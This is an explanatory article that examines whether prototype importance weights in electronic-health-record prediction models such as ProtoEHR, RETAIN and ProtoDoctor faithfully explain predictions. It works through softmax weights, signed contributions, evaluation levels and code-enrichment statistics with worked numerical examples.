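# Prototype importance weights as clinical explanations of predictions from health records

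## Prototype weights in health record models and the claims made for them

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital record of a patient's visits, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and measurements. Researchers train machine learning models on these records to predict outcomes such as death, readmission and length of stay. Some of these are prototype models, which learn a set of vectors (lists of numbers) called prototypes during training. Each prototype represents a typical code, visit or patient. Before making a prediction, the model compares the new patient with its prototypes and gives each prototype an importance weight between 0 and 1. Developers often offer these weights as an explanation that a doctor can follow, for example that the model predicts a long stay because the patient resembles a particular typical case.

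*Recent Advances in Predictive Modeling with Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists explainability among the main difficulties of the field, because clinicians struggle to trust and use a model whose workings they cannot follow.

### From a patient's record to a prediction

Wang and colleagues define a patient's record as a sequence of time-stamped visits. A visit can hold demographic data, images, clinical notes, series of measurements and clinical codes. A clinical code is a standard label for a diagnosis, procedure or drug. It can be a single entry, such as one in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), or a broader category that groups several entries.

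*ProtoEHR* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype model of the same name that represents each visit only as an unordered set of codes. A short visit might enter the model as "nonspecific chest pain, essential hypertension, electrocardiogram". The input therefore does not show whether a procedure took place in the first or last hour of the stay.

Most prototype models for health records use MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of deidentified records from one Boston hospital. After preprocessing, Cai and colleagues had 5,453 patients with 14,330 visits from MIMIC-III and 51,473 patients with 167,042 visits from MIMIC-IV. The average MIMIC-IV patient had 3.25 visits with 21.6 codes each, out of a vocabulary of 708. Results from either database reflect that hospital's patients and coding habits.

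ProtoEHR has five tasks. For mortality and readmission, the input is every visit except the last. The model predicts whether, within 30 days of the second-to-last visit, the patient returns (readmission) or dies during the last visit (mortality). For length of stay, the input includes the codes of the latest visit, and the model assigns that visit to one of ten classes. There is one class for stays under one day, one for each further day up to about a week, one for the second week and one for anything over 14 days. The other two tasks are recommending drugs from 201 candidates and recognising 25 groups of diagnoses.

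ProtoEHR ranked first or second against six earlier models on every metric that Cai and colleagues report, but its absolute scores are modest. In predicting length of stay on MIMIC-IV, it reached an F1 score of 31.9 out of 100 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms), while the best competitor reached 29.7. An importance weight can explain at most the class that the model predicted, and with scores like these, the prediction will often be wrong.

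### Embeddings, attention and softmax

A model cannot calculate with the names of codes, so it first turns each code, visit or patient into an embedding, which is also a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until records that relate to the outcome in similar ways tend to have embeddings that are close together. A prototype has as many numbers as an embedding, so the model can compare the two.

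Attention is a standard way to make the comparison. The model computes a score for each prototype, in the simplest case by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

Suppose a patient has the embedding (2, 1) and there are three prototypes, A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, 0). The scores are 2, 1 and −2. Raising e to these powers gives 7.389, 2.718 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum, 10.242, gives weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The model mixes the prototypes, or transformed versions of them, in these proportions, and a final layer turns the mixture into a prediction. ProtoEHR does this separately for code-level, visit-level and patient-level prototypes, and another softmax gives each group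 a level weight.

The weights always sum to 1, so one prototype can gain weight only if others lose it. They measure how well each prototype matches the patient relative to the others, so a high weight does not prove a close resemblance. If every score in the example fell by 10, to −8, −9 and −12, the weights would still be 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, although the patient would now match all the prototypes badly.

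### Where prototypes came from

Prototype networks began with images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a layer of learned prototypes into a neural network, added a decoder that turned each prototype back into a picture, and described the explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) used prototypes that represent parts of images instead of whole images. Their bird classifier scores how strongly features such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow appear in a photograph, then predicts the species from a weighted sum of the scores. Each prototype is identical to the network's encoding of a patch from a training image, so a person can look at that patch.

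Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, applied the idea to sequences in a model named ProSeNet, which they compared to the way physicians draw on past patients. Their worked example is a restaurant review that praises the pizza and complains about the service. The model classifies it as negative based on two stored reviews. One has a similarity of 0.69 to the new review and a weight of 2.1 towards "negative", and the other has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. The reader can therefore see separately how much each prototype resembles the case and how far it pushes the outcome.

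The first motive for using prototypes in health record models was accuracy. *GRASP* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) clusters similar patients and combines information from the cluster centres with the patient's own embedding, to help where a record is sparse. *PRISM* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses prototype patients to make up for missing measurements. *Predict and Interpret Health Risk Using EHR through Typical Patients* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses real patients as prototypes in its model, PPN, and reports each one's age, sex, diagnosis and outcome.

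ProtoEHR's prototypes start as random vectors and are never tied to a single patient, so none has a patient record to look up. They have to be interpreted from the codes of the patients for whom they have the most weight.

### The claim for ProtoEHR

Cai and colleagues report that as length of stay increases, some prototypes steadily gain weight and others lose it. They find that this pattern makes medical sense, because codes for serious surgery are common among the patients of prototypes linked to long stays, and codes for minor complaints are common among those of prototypes linked to short stays. They conclude from this that clinicians can use the model to "pinpoint the medical codes/conditions" behind a patient's deterioration, and that hospital managers can use it to look for faulty devices or oversights.

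Rana, Shaker and colleagues (2026) go further in *Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare*, calling prototype methods "naturally interpretable" and deriving advice from them. For one synthetic individual, their system estimates a 91.4% risk of type 2 diabetes and simulates a drop to about 47.0% if the person adopts the lifestyle of the nearest healthy prototype. Both figures are model outputs, and the drop was not measured in a real person.

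Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) are much more reserved in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of prototype models in medical imaging. In their view, comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model easier to interpret than a linear classifier. Interpretability depends on how the developers constrain the prototypes, tie them to concrete data and validate them. This view is the safer starting point for ProtoEHR, whose prototypes are not tied to concrete cases.

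### What "clinically valid" can mean

The claim that such weights are clinically valid can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Whether a prototype's weight drives the prediction is a question of faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation reflects what the model computes. Suppose two prototypes receive weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the final layer responds to both in the same way. Swapping the weights would then leave the prediction unchanged, even if the larger weight looks sensible.

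A prototype may still lack clinical meaning even when it is a real patient. In the kidney disease data of Yu and colleagues, typical patient 0 is a 59-year-old man with diabetes. The patients whose closest match is typical patient 0 are 39 years old on average, 11.6% of them are male and 9.8% have diabetes. These descriptions come from two separate tables. If both tables use the same numbering, typical patient 0 is very different from the group he represents.

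A prototype can have a clear meaning, such as heart surgery, while the model links it to an outcome in a way that contradicts what doctors know. Plausibility is agreement with clinicians or the medical literature. Zhang and colleagues appealed to it when they reported that GRASP's findings, which they checked under the guidance of medical experts, fit existing medical knowledge. Plausibility is desirable, but a pattern can be present in the data and familiar to doctors without having any part in the model's calculation.

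Researchers also need to measure how people judge the prototypes of each model, as *ProtoSSL* (2026) points out for a model that reads electrocardiograms. In that study, seven final-year medical students reviewed 20 test cases. They judged whether each prototype was a good example of its diagnosis and, separately, whether it convincingly matched the patient. Their answers are evidence about how plausible the explanations seem, but don't show whether the explanations faithfully reflect how the model makes its predictions.

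The last question is whether the explanation is actionable, meaning that a clinician who knows it makes a better decision than they would have made without it. A surgeon who learns that a bypass operation predicts a long hospital stay has a true and plausible explanation but will probably do nothing differently.

### Five levels of evaluation

Le and colleagues turn these distinctions into a five-level scheme. They designed it for images, and their survey excludes studies that use only tabular health records, so the last column below adapts their questions to clinical codes.

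| Level | Link under test | Question for an image model | Counterpart for a health record model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prototype branch to prediction | Does the prediction change when the prototype branch is off? | The same, where the patient's own embedding also feeds the prediction |
| 2 | Input to prototype | Does similarity fall without the highlighted region? | Does the weight fall without the codes that supposedly define the prototype? |
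| 3 | Prototype to prediction | Does the prediction change without the prototype? | The same |
| 4 | Prototype to clinical concept | Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful? | Do clinicians recognise a condition or a course of care in its codes? |
| 5 | Explanation to clinician | Do clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone? | The same |

Levels 2 and 3 together test faithfulness, level 4 covers clinical meaning and plausibility, and level 5 covers actionability. Level 1 applies only to hybrid models such as GRASP, in which information can reach the prediction without passing through the prototypes. GRASP adds the patient's own embedding to the information from the cluster. PPN also relies on the patient's own data, and Yu and colleagues tested how well it predicts from the similarities to typical patients alone. They compared the AUPRC, a measure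 of how well a model ranks cases that is most informative when the outcome is rare. It fell from 0.760 to 0.671 on the kidney data and from 0.542 to 0.473 on MIMIC-III, but only from 0.801 to 0.784 on a third dataset. On two of the three datasets, a list of similar patients therefore leaves out a good part of what the model uses.

Each level tests a different link, and any link can break while the others hold, so a model that passes one level has not necessarily passed those below it. Deleting the heart surgery codes from a record may lower the weight of a "heart surgery" prototype, as level 2 requires, but if that prototype has almost no effect on the final layer's output, it fails level 3. A prototype can also pass level 3 and fail level 4. In imaging, Le and colleagues describe prototypes that influence the prediction but respond to text markers on radiographs instead of disease. The equivalent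 in a hospital record would be a prototype that tracks a billing habit.

Clinicians may also recognise a prototype immediately even though it has no influence on the output, in which case level 4 holds without level 3. Success on the first four levels also does not guarantee success on the fifth. In the only reader study with clinicians that the survey found, predictions improved the clinicians' accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it significantly further.

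For a claim like the one about ProtoEHR, it makes sense to start with how the model uses an importance weight to get from the patient's embedding to the output. The next checks are which codes lie behind each prototype and when hospital staff recorded them, because a code that exists only after discharge cannot support a forecast at admission. Until these points are clear, a trend between weight and length of stay is hard to interpret. Tests that remove or alter prototypes can then show whether the weights drive the prediction. Comparison with published evidence and clinicians' judgement comes after these tests, because agreement means little if a weight has no effect. The final check is whether anyone makes better decisions after seeing the weights.

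## Working out what an importance weight does in the prediction

ProtoEHR first calculates importance weights from a patient's codes, then uses the weights to calculate a prediction. The second calculation is simple enough to work out exactly from the published equations, but the first is not, and this limits what a reader can learn from a weight.

### From codes to a patient vector

ProtoEHR starts from a knowledge graph, a network of clinical codes joined by links such as "causes". Cai and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to propose links between pairs of codes. A second language model, GPT-4, checked 30,000 of them and accepted 14,378, and a classifier trained on GPT-4's judgements selected another 71,890. The graph has 86,268 links of 269 types.

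A graph neural network called CompGCN then updates each code's embedding using the embeddings of its neighbours. With one layer, only direct neighbours affect the embedding, while with four layers, the most that Cai and colleagues tried, codes up to four links away do too. The embedding for a coronary bypass operation therefore partly reflects the diagnoses and drugs linked to it, whether or not they are in the patient's record.

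ProtoEHR next averages the embeddings of a visit's codes into one visit vector, giving every code the same share. MIMIC-IV visits have 21.6 codes on average, and in a visit of that size, a bypass operation and high blood pressure each have a share of just under 5%. If the staff record twice as many codes, each code's share halves.

ProtoEHR then passes the visits in order through a Transformer, a network in which each item in a sequence draws on the others through attention. ProtoEHR uses only the output for the last visit as the patient's vector, so earlier visits affect that vector only through attention.

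ProtoEHR uses prototypes at all three levels (codes, visits and patients). At each level, it first uses the embeddings to turn each stored prototype into an "enhanced" prototype. It then adds a mixture of the enhanced prototypes to each embedding, a step that Cai and colleagues call infusion.

In the last stage, fusion, ProtoEHR compares the patient's vector with the code-level, visit-level and patient-level prototypes separately and mixes each group into one vector. It then mixes these three vectors into a final vector. For each outcome, a linear layer multiplies the final vector by a set of learned output weights and adds a constant to give a score.

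### Similarity weights, importance weights and level weights

The phrase "the weight of a prototype" could refer to any of three weights in this process. The table uses the equation numbers from Cai and colleagues.

| Weight | Equation | What the model compares | What the weight controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity weight | 4 (infusion) | A code, visit or patient with the enhanced prototypes of its own level | The mixture added to that embedding |
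| Importance weight | 5 (fusion) | The patient's vector with the prototypes of one level | The mixture that forms the level's vector |
| Level weight | 6 (fusion) | Each level's vector with one learned vector | The mixture of the three levels |

The heat maps relating prototypes to length of stay show importance weights. A separate bar chart shows the level weights for each task, averaged over the test patients. Cai and colleagues call the quantity in the heat maps importance "in cross-attention", which fits equation 5, and a short calculation rules out equation 4.

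The patient-level prototypes are numbered from 0 and include a number 13, so there were at least 14. The only option that large in the developers' search range is 16. Equation 4 applies softmax directly to cosine similarities, which measure the angle between two vectors and lie between −1 and 1. Even if a patient's vector matched one prototype perfectly and pointed exactly away from the other 15, the matching prototype's similarity weight would be only e / (e + 15/e), or 0.33. Prototype 0 reaches 0.62 among patients with long stays, which equation 4 cannot produce.

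Splitting the weight equally among 16 prototypes would give each one 0.0625. A weight of 0.62 is about ten times that, and the 0.18 that prototype 13 reaches among patients with short stays is about three times.

In equation 5, the model compares the prototypes with the vector of the whole patient, even at the code level. A high weight on a code-level prototype therefore does not mean that one of the patient's codes resembles it.

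The model applies two separate learned matrices to each prototype. One produces a key, which determines how well a patient matches the prototype. The other produces a value vector, which is what the prototype adds to the mixture. Nothing in the equations ties the value vector to the key, so a prototype whose key matches heart surgery patients could have a value vector that raises the score for a long stay, lowers it or barely changes it.

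### From the weights to the score

After training, the value vectors and the output weights no longer change. The fusion step and the linear layer only multiply and add once the weights are known, so the order of these operations does not matter. Instead of mixing the value vectors and then applying the output weights, one can apply the output weights to each value vector first. This gives one fixed number for each prototype and outcome, here called its coefficient. The score is then:

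score for an outcome = constant + sum over all prototypes of (level weight × importance weight × coefficient)

The score for outcome k is b_k + Σ β_t a_tj (w_k · v_tj), where β_t is the weight of level t, a_tj is the importance weight of prototype j at that level, v_tj is the prototype's value vector, w_k is the vector of output weights for the outcome, and b_k is the constant. Each term in the sum is one prototype's signed contribution, the amount by which it raises or lowers the score.

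In this formula, only the weights differ between patients, so any information about a patient must reach ProtoEHR's output through them. Within the developers' search range, there are between 38 and 112 importance weights, plus three level weights determined by them. GRASP and PPN also pass the patient's own data directly to the output. In this respect, there is a stronger case for saying that prototypes explain ProtoEHR's predictions.

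The same formula shows why a weight alone is not enough to explain a prediction. Each patient has a single set of weights, which the model uses for all ten length-of-stay classes. An importance weight of 0.62 therefore counts equally towards "under one day" and "over 14 days", and only the coefficients distinguish the classes. Cai and colleagues report weights, the codes of highly weighted patients and a clustering of the weights, but none of these gives the coefficients.

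### A large weight with a small contribution

For an invented patient, prototype A has an importance weight of 0.62 and prototype B has a weight of 0.18. Both are patient-level prototypes, and the level weight is 0.4. The vectors have two numbers each to keep the arithmetic short. The output weights for "over 14 days" are (1, −1), and the value vectors are (1.3, 1.0) for A and (−1.2, 0.8) for B.

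The coefficient of A is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3, and the coefficient of B is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0. The contributions follow:

- **A:** 0.4 × 0.62 × 0.3 = 0.074
- **B:** 0.4 × 0.18 × (−2.0) = −0.144

Prototype A has more than three times the weight of B, but B moves the score almost twice as far, and in the opposite direction. A heat map of the weights would rank A first and would not show that B lowers the score for a long stay.

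Researchers have found the same problem in language models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that attention adds up weighted vectors, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. In the language model BERT, they found that the markers separating passages received large attention weights but had short vectors, which largely offset the weights.

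A value vector's effect on the prediction depends on its direction as well as its length. In the example, A's value vector is longer than B's, but most of that length is in directions that don't affect the outcome. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) therefore multiply the attention weight by the vector's relative length and by how closely its direction matches that of the layer's output. Unlike an attention weight, the product can be negative.

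They compared this measure with three simpler ones in four language models by removing the vectors that each measure ranked as most or least important. Raw attention weights performed worst. These experiments did not involve prototypes, but the algebra is the same. ProtoEHR is also easier to analyse than a language model because only a linear layer follows the mixture, so one can compare each value vector directly with the outcome instead of with an intermediate result.

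### Choosing a baseline for the contributions

The contributions add up exactly to the score, but their signs depend on the choice of zero point. The products of each importance weight and its level weight add up to 1 across all of a patient's prototypes. Adding 1 to every coefficient for an outcome and subtracting 1 from the constant would therefore leave every prediction unchanged. In the example, however, A's contribution would rise to 0.322 and B's would become −0.072, so A would now look more influential.

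Measuring the coefficients against a stated baseline solves this problem. A sensible baseline is the average coefficient across the test patients, with each prototype's coefficient weighted by the importance it receives. If this average is 0.1 in the original example, A's coefficient is 0.2 above the baseline and B's is 2.1 below it, which gives contributions of 0.050 and −0.151. These contributions stay the same however the model divides the score between the constant and the coefficients.

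Interpreting a weight for length of stay also requires comparing classes. A softmax turns the ten class scores into probabilities, so a prototype that adds the same amount to all ten scores has no effect on the prediction. The useful figure is the prototype's contribution to one class minus its contribution to another, for example "over 14 days" minus "one to two days".

Even with a proper baseline, a prototype's contribution differs from the change that removing it would cause. If A were removed, the softmax would divide its share among the remaining patient-level prototypes. The level weight would also change, because ProtoEHR calculates it from the mixture that A helped to form. Measuring the full effect of removing A requires a deletion test.

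### Which prototypes the fusion step uses

The formula with fixed coefficients holds only if the fusion step uses the stored prototypes. Cai and colleagues write equation 5 with H, their symbol for stored prototypes, rather than Ĥ, their symbol for enhanced prototypes, so the formula follows from the paper as printed. The code could differ, so a reader should check it.

The enhanced prototypes depend on the data the model is processing. If the fusion step used them, the value vectors could change between runs, and information about patients could reach the output through the prototypes as well as the weights. Developers could still calculate contributions for a single run, but could not publish one table of coefficients that holds for every patient.

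Anyone with the trained model can check this in two steps. The first is to record the fusion step's value vectors for several groups of patients and see whether they stay the same. The second is to recalculate some scores from the constant, the weights and the coefficients. If the results match the model's scores up to rounding error, the formula describes the program correctly.

### Why a patient receives a particular weight

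The formula shows how a weight of 0.62 affects the score, but not why the patient received that weight. The weight depends on every step before fusion: up to four layers of CompGCN, three rounds of infusion, the averaging of codes, up to four layers of the Transformer, and the learned matrices that match patients to prototypes. Because of these steps, a weight can't be traced back to a single code through a simple sum.

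Much of the model's accuracy comes from the knowledge graph. When Cai and colleagues removed it, the F1 score for length of stay on MIMIC-IV fell from 31.9 to 29.2, and the AUPRC for mortality fell from 17.0 to 8.9. The model uses the graph before it calculates any importance weights, so a list of weights cannot show which relations between codes improved the predictions.

Other patients may also influence the result. During infusion, a patient's vector receives a mixture of enhanced prototypes, which are computed using a set of patients. It is unclear from Equation 3 whether this set is the whole dataset or just the current batch. If it is the batch, the same record could receive slightly different importance weights in different batches. Running one patient in several batches would show whether the weights change and by how much.

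### RETAIN: signed contributions for each code

Health record models had signed contributions years before ProtoEHR. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) is an attention model that predicts heart failure from a patient's visits. It has no prototypes, but its weights raise the same question of interpretation. Choi and colleagues wrote that a visit's attention weight shows "which visit is influential in prediction but not why".

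RETAIN represents each visit as the sum of its code embeddings. It multiplies this sum by one weight for the visit and by a second set of weights, one for each number in the embedding. A linear layer then produces the score. Because the embeddings are added together, Choi and colleagues could calculate a contribution for every code in every visit by multiplying its embedding by these weights and those of the linear layer. In ProtoEHR, the same kind of calculation can give a contribution for each prototype, but not for each code.

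In one example from Choi and colleagues, RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure for a patient with heart rhythm and valve problems. When they added two types of drug used to treat the rhythm disorder to the record, the drugs received negative contributions and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. A visit's attention weight comes from a softmax and cannot be negative, so it could not have shown that the drugs lowered the score.

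In another of their examples, they reversed the order of the visits in the original record, without the added drugs, and the risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. The codes and their embeddings had not changed, so the difference must have come from the two sets of weights. RETAIN produces these weights with recurrent neural networks, which read the visits in sequence and are hard to interpret. The contributions treat the weights as given, so they are exact for one prediction but do not explain how the weights arose.

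### ProtoPatient: distance to a diagnosis

ProtoPatient avoids the problem of direction by giving each prototype one fixed meaning. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which was designed to predict 1,266 diagnoses from the notes available when a patient enters hospital. Each diagnosis has one prototype. The model calculates the distance between the patient's note and the prototype, then applies a sigmoid function to the negative distance to get a value between 0 and 1.

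A shorter distance therefore always means a higher score for that diagnosis, and the prototype has no effect on the scores for other diagnoses. No separate coefficient could make a close match lower the score. As printed, the equation gives a maximum score of 0.5, at a distance of zero. The scores can rank patients by risk, but a reader should not take them as probabilities.

This clarity comes with less flexibility. Van Aken and colleagues acknowledge that most diagnoses can present in several ways, which a single prototype cannot represent separately. The distance is also only part of the explanation, because ProtoPatient uses attention to select the words relevant to each diagnosis and builds a different version of the note from them. To understand why a patient is close to the prototype for sepsis, a doctor still has to check which words the model selected.

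### ProtoDoctor: strength times risk

ProtoDoctor allows many prototypes to affect one outcome and still shows the direction of each one's effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built it in *Think as a Doctor* to predict death using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its 50 clinical-course prototypes represent typical changes in measurements such as blood pressure and breathing rate. Another 20 represent demographic cohorts, defined by characteristics such as age, sex and body mass index.

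The model measures how strongly each clinical course is present by multiplying a cosine similarity by a scaling factor and applying a sigmoid. Unlike softmax weights, these strengths don't have to add up to 1, so a patient can have high strengths for several courses or for none. With a scaling factor of 5, which Li and colleagues give as an example, a cosine similarity of 0.6 becomes a strength of 0.95 and one of −0.6 becomes 0.05. A similarity of 0 becomes 0.5, so a strength of 0.5 means no particular resemblance, not a moderate one.

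Each course has a learned risk, which can be positive or negative. ProtoDoctor assigns the patient to one cohort and adjusts the risk of every course for that cohort. It multiplies each adjusted risk by the strength of the course, adds the results to a separate risk for the cohort itself, and turns the total into a probability. The coefficients are explicit in the model, so a reader does not have to derive them.

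In one published case, the cohort adjustment raised the predicted risk for a patient who died from 79.99% to 99.51%. The score before the sigmoid rose from about 1.4 to 5.3, so the adjustment contributed 3.9, almost three times as much as everything else combined. The assigned cohort is characterised by obesity, so a doctor can ask whether obesity justifies multiplying the odds of death by about 50, a question that a list of prototype strengths alone would not have prompted.

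The split between basic risk and adjustment also involves a choice, because adding a constant to the basic risk of a course and subtracting it from the adjustments for all 20 cohorts would not change any prediction. Li and colleagues penalise large adjustments during training, which favours one split, so the size of an adjustment depends partly on this penalty.

As in ProtoEHR, the early part of the calculation is hard to interpret. ProtoDoctor processes the measurements with recurrent networks and attention layers before comparing them with any prototype. The additive formula shows how a strength of 0.95 changes the risk, but not which measurements produced that strength.

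### Linking a prototype to a real patient

Li and colleagues make ProtoDoctor's prototypes readable through projection. They replace each clinical-course prototype with the embedding of the training admission that has the highest cosine similarity to it, and they do the same for the cohorts. A doctor can then look at the actual blood pressure and breathing curves of one intensive care patient.

ProtoPatient also shows real patients. It displays the training notes closest to a prototype, but still uses the learned vector for the prediction. The displayed patient therefore illustrates the prototype, and how well it does so depends on the distance between the two. Van Aken and colleagues suggest presenting these distances to show how much patients with the same diagnosis vary.

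*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends prototypes that correspond to real patients, so that a doctor can see an actual record. If developers use synthetic prototypes, it recommends keeping them interpretable, for example as a set of plausible laboratory values. ProtoEHR's prototypes currently meet neither condition.

Even a real patient may represent the group badly, as typical patient 0 in PPN appears to do.

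### Questions to ask before reading the weights

A reader can put the following questions to the paper, the code or the developers of any prototype model:

- **Which weight does the plot show?** If the weights are shares that add up to 1, the reader also needs the match scores from before the softmax, because a large share can hide a poor match.
- **Can information reach the output without passing through the prototypes?** If so, the weights explain only part of the prediction.
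- **What is the coefficient of each prototype for each outcome?** For ProtoEHR's 16 patient-level prototypes and ten length-of-stay classes, this would be a table of 160 numbers, with a stated baseline.
- **Do the coefficients stay the same for every patient?** If they change, the developers have to report contributions for each prediction separately.
- **Does the model calculate with the patient it displays?** If it only retrieves a similar patient, the reader needs to know how similar that patient is to the prototype.
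- **How does the model get from the record to the weights?** If this step involves several layers of a neural network, a list of typical codes is a hypothesis about what the prototype responds to, and someone has to test it by changing the codes.

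## Finding which clinical codes are behind a prototype

Because no ProtoEHR prototype corresponds to a real patient, Cai and colleagues looked for each prototype's clinical meaning in the codes most common among patients for whom it has a high weight.

### The 300 patients with the highest weight

For length of stay on MIMIC-IV, Cai and colleagues ranked patients by their importance weight on one patient-level prototype and kept the top 300. They then counted the codes in each patient's last visit and listed the five most frequent diagnoses and procedures. They published the lists for two prototypes:

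| | Prototype 0 | Prototype 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Residual codes; unclassified | Essential hypertension |
| | Essential hypertension | Nonspecific chest pain |
| | Disorders of lipid metabolism | Residual codes; unclassified |
| | Complications of surgical procedures or medical care | Alcohol-related disorders |
| | Other aftercare | Cardiac dysrhythmias |
| Procedures | Other vascular catheterization; not heart | Other diagnostic procedures |
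| | Extracorporeal circulation auxiliary to open heart procedures | Routine chest X-ray |
| | Enteral and parenteral nutrition | Electrocardiogram |
| | Coronary artery bypass graft | Other therapeutic procedures |
| | Other operating room procedures on vessels other than head and neck | Other CT scan |

These are broad categories, and "residual codes; unclassified" contains codes that don't fit in any other category. Extracorporeal circulation means a heart-lung machine pumped the patient's blood during surgery, and enteral and parenteral nutrition means feeding through a tube or a vein.

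Prototype 0 gains weight as stays get longer, while prototype 13 loses weight. Cai and colleagues interpreted surgical complications, vascular catheterization and extracorporeal circulation as signs of severe illness with a slow recovery. They interpreted chest pain, alcohol-related disorders and routine chest X-rays as signs of milder problems that allow early discharge.

This interpretation uses only six of the 20 entries. Cai and colleagues also knew which prototype went with long stays before they interpreted the codes, and they argued that the codes of prototype 13 "should" be less severe because its weight falls. Knowing this made it easy to find support in a list of ten codes. Cardiac dysrhythmias, for example, range from harmless to fatal, so they could have supported either interpretation.

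The lists also omit drugs and earlier visits, although both can affect the weight. They don't include percentages, so anywhere from 30 to 250 of the 300 patients could have had the bypass operation. Cai and colleagues don't state which patients they ranked. If they ranked the test set, as in their other analyses of the weights, the 300 were the top 2.9% of about 10,300 patients. A patient can be in the top 300 for several prototypes, and some of the patients listed for prototype 13 may have a higher weight for another prototype.

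At least 12 other patient-level prototypes have no published codes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) shows with a penguin example that an explanation with only the most strongly activated prototype can be misleading. If a patient's weight for prototype 0 is 0.62, the other prototypes still have a combined weight of 0.38, and a reader knows the codes of only one of them.

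### Common codes and characteristic codes

Essential hypertension and "residual codes; unclassified" appear in both lists. Counting favours codes that are common among all patients, so these two entries give little information about what distinguishes the prototypes.

Violán, Roso-Llorach and colleagues (2018), in *Multimorbidity patterns with K-means nonhierarchical cluster analysis*, met the same problem when they grouped 408,994 patients from Catalonia by their diagnoses. In one group of men, metabolic disorders were the second most frequent diagnosis, at 26.4%, but 42.2% of all the men had them. Viral hepatitis affected 16.6% of the group, about five times the 3.2% among all the men. A list of the group's five most frequent diagnoses would have included metabolic disorders and left out hepatitis.

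Violán and colleagues therefore divided the first percentage by the second. For a prototype, this ratio is the enrichment of a code:

enrichment = share of the prototype's patients with the code / share of all patients with the code

A ratio of 1 means the code is as common in the group as elsewhere. Violán and colleagues considered a disease to be characteristic of a group if its ratio was at least 2.

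The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 10,000 test patients, of whom 300 form the prototype's group:

| Code | All patients | Top 300 | Enrichment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential hypertension | 4,200 (42%) | 132 (44%) | 1.05 | 0.91 to 1.18 |
| Coronary bypass | 250 (2.5%) | 90 (30%) | 12 | 9.9 to 14.1 |

Bypass surgery distinguishes the group better than hypertension does, although hypertension is more frequent in it. The first step in calculating the intervals is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/300), where p is the code's share of the top 300. For hypertension, this gives 38.4% to 49.6%. Dividing both ends by the overall share of 42% gives 0.91 to 1.18. This interval includes 1, so hypertension may not be enriched at all. This simple calculation treats the overall share as exact.

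A high ratio for a rare code can come from very few patients. If 20 of the 10,000 patients have a code and three of them are in the top 300, the enrichment is 5. The simple formula is unreliable for such small counts, and an exact method gives an interval from about 1 to 14.

The number of comparisons is another problem, since 708 codes and 16 prototypes give 11,328 ratios. Even if no code were associated with any prototype, about 570 of the 95% intervals would exclude 1 by chance. One solution is to pick the enriched codes using the validation patients and then check them on the test patients.

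Enrichment can also be below 1. In *Comorbidity patterns and sex differences in late-onset Alzheimer's disease using electronic records*, one group of patients had two conditions that were more common than elsewhere and 1,581 that were less common, including essential hypertension. Short records could explain such a pattern. Prototype 13's patients could also have short records, so it would help to know how many codes they have.

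### Heart surgery or severe illness?

Prototype 0 may represent heart surgery, which is a narrower interpretation than "severe illness". Its codes include coronary bypass and extracorporeal circulation, which surgeons use in open-heart operations. They also include lipid disorders and hypertension, which are common in people with coronary disease. The prototype's weight may rise with length of stay because heart surgery patients need a long time to recover.

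Prototype 13 can also be interpreted more narrowly, because chest pain, an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and perhaps a CT scan fit a patient whom doctors examined for a heart problem and then sent home. In that case, the two prototypes would contrast heart surgery with a check for heart disease, and might have little to do with how ill patients are in general.

A label can also leave out a second common condition. *Identifying multimorbidity clusters in an unselected population of hospitalised patients* names ten groups of patients after their most common condition. In the group named after hypertension, 59.0% of patients also had atrial fibrillation or flutter, compared with 19.9% of all patients. For prototype 0, the published lists don't show whether the codes occurred together, so the group could consist only of heart surgery patients or also include other patients who needed tube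 feeding.

The two interpretations imply different weights for some patients. If prototype 0 represents heart surgery, the model should give it a high weight for a patient who recovers quickly from a simple bypass and a low weight for a patient with severe sepsis and no operation. If it represents severe illness, the weights should be reversed. Anyone with the trained model could compare the weights for these two groups of patients.

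It also helps to check what share of the patients with a code belong to the prototype's group, which Violán and colleagues call exclusivity. In the invented example, 90 of the 250 bypass patients are in the top 300, so exclusivity is 36%. A reader would want to know why the other 64% are outside the group. *12-year evolution of multimorbidity patterns among older adults* names groups after diseases with an enrichment of at least 2 or an exclusivity of at least 20%. The exclusivity threshold is much stricter for a small group. If the group holds 3% of all patients, a code needs an enrichment of 6.7 to reach 20% exclusivity.

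### Codes that accompany other codes

A code can be enriched just because it often occurs with another enriched code. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 75% of bypass patients have a lipid disorder, compared with 30% of everyone else. The overall share is then 31%. In a group where 30% of patients had a bypass, the expected share with a lipid disorder is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 30% = 43.5%, even if the prototype does not respond to lipid disorders. If the actual share is 44%, the enrichment is 1.4 compared with all patients, but only 1.01 compared with the expected share.

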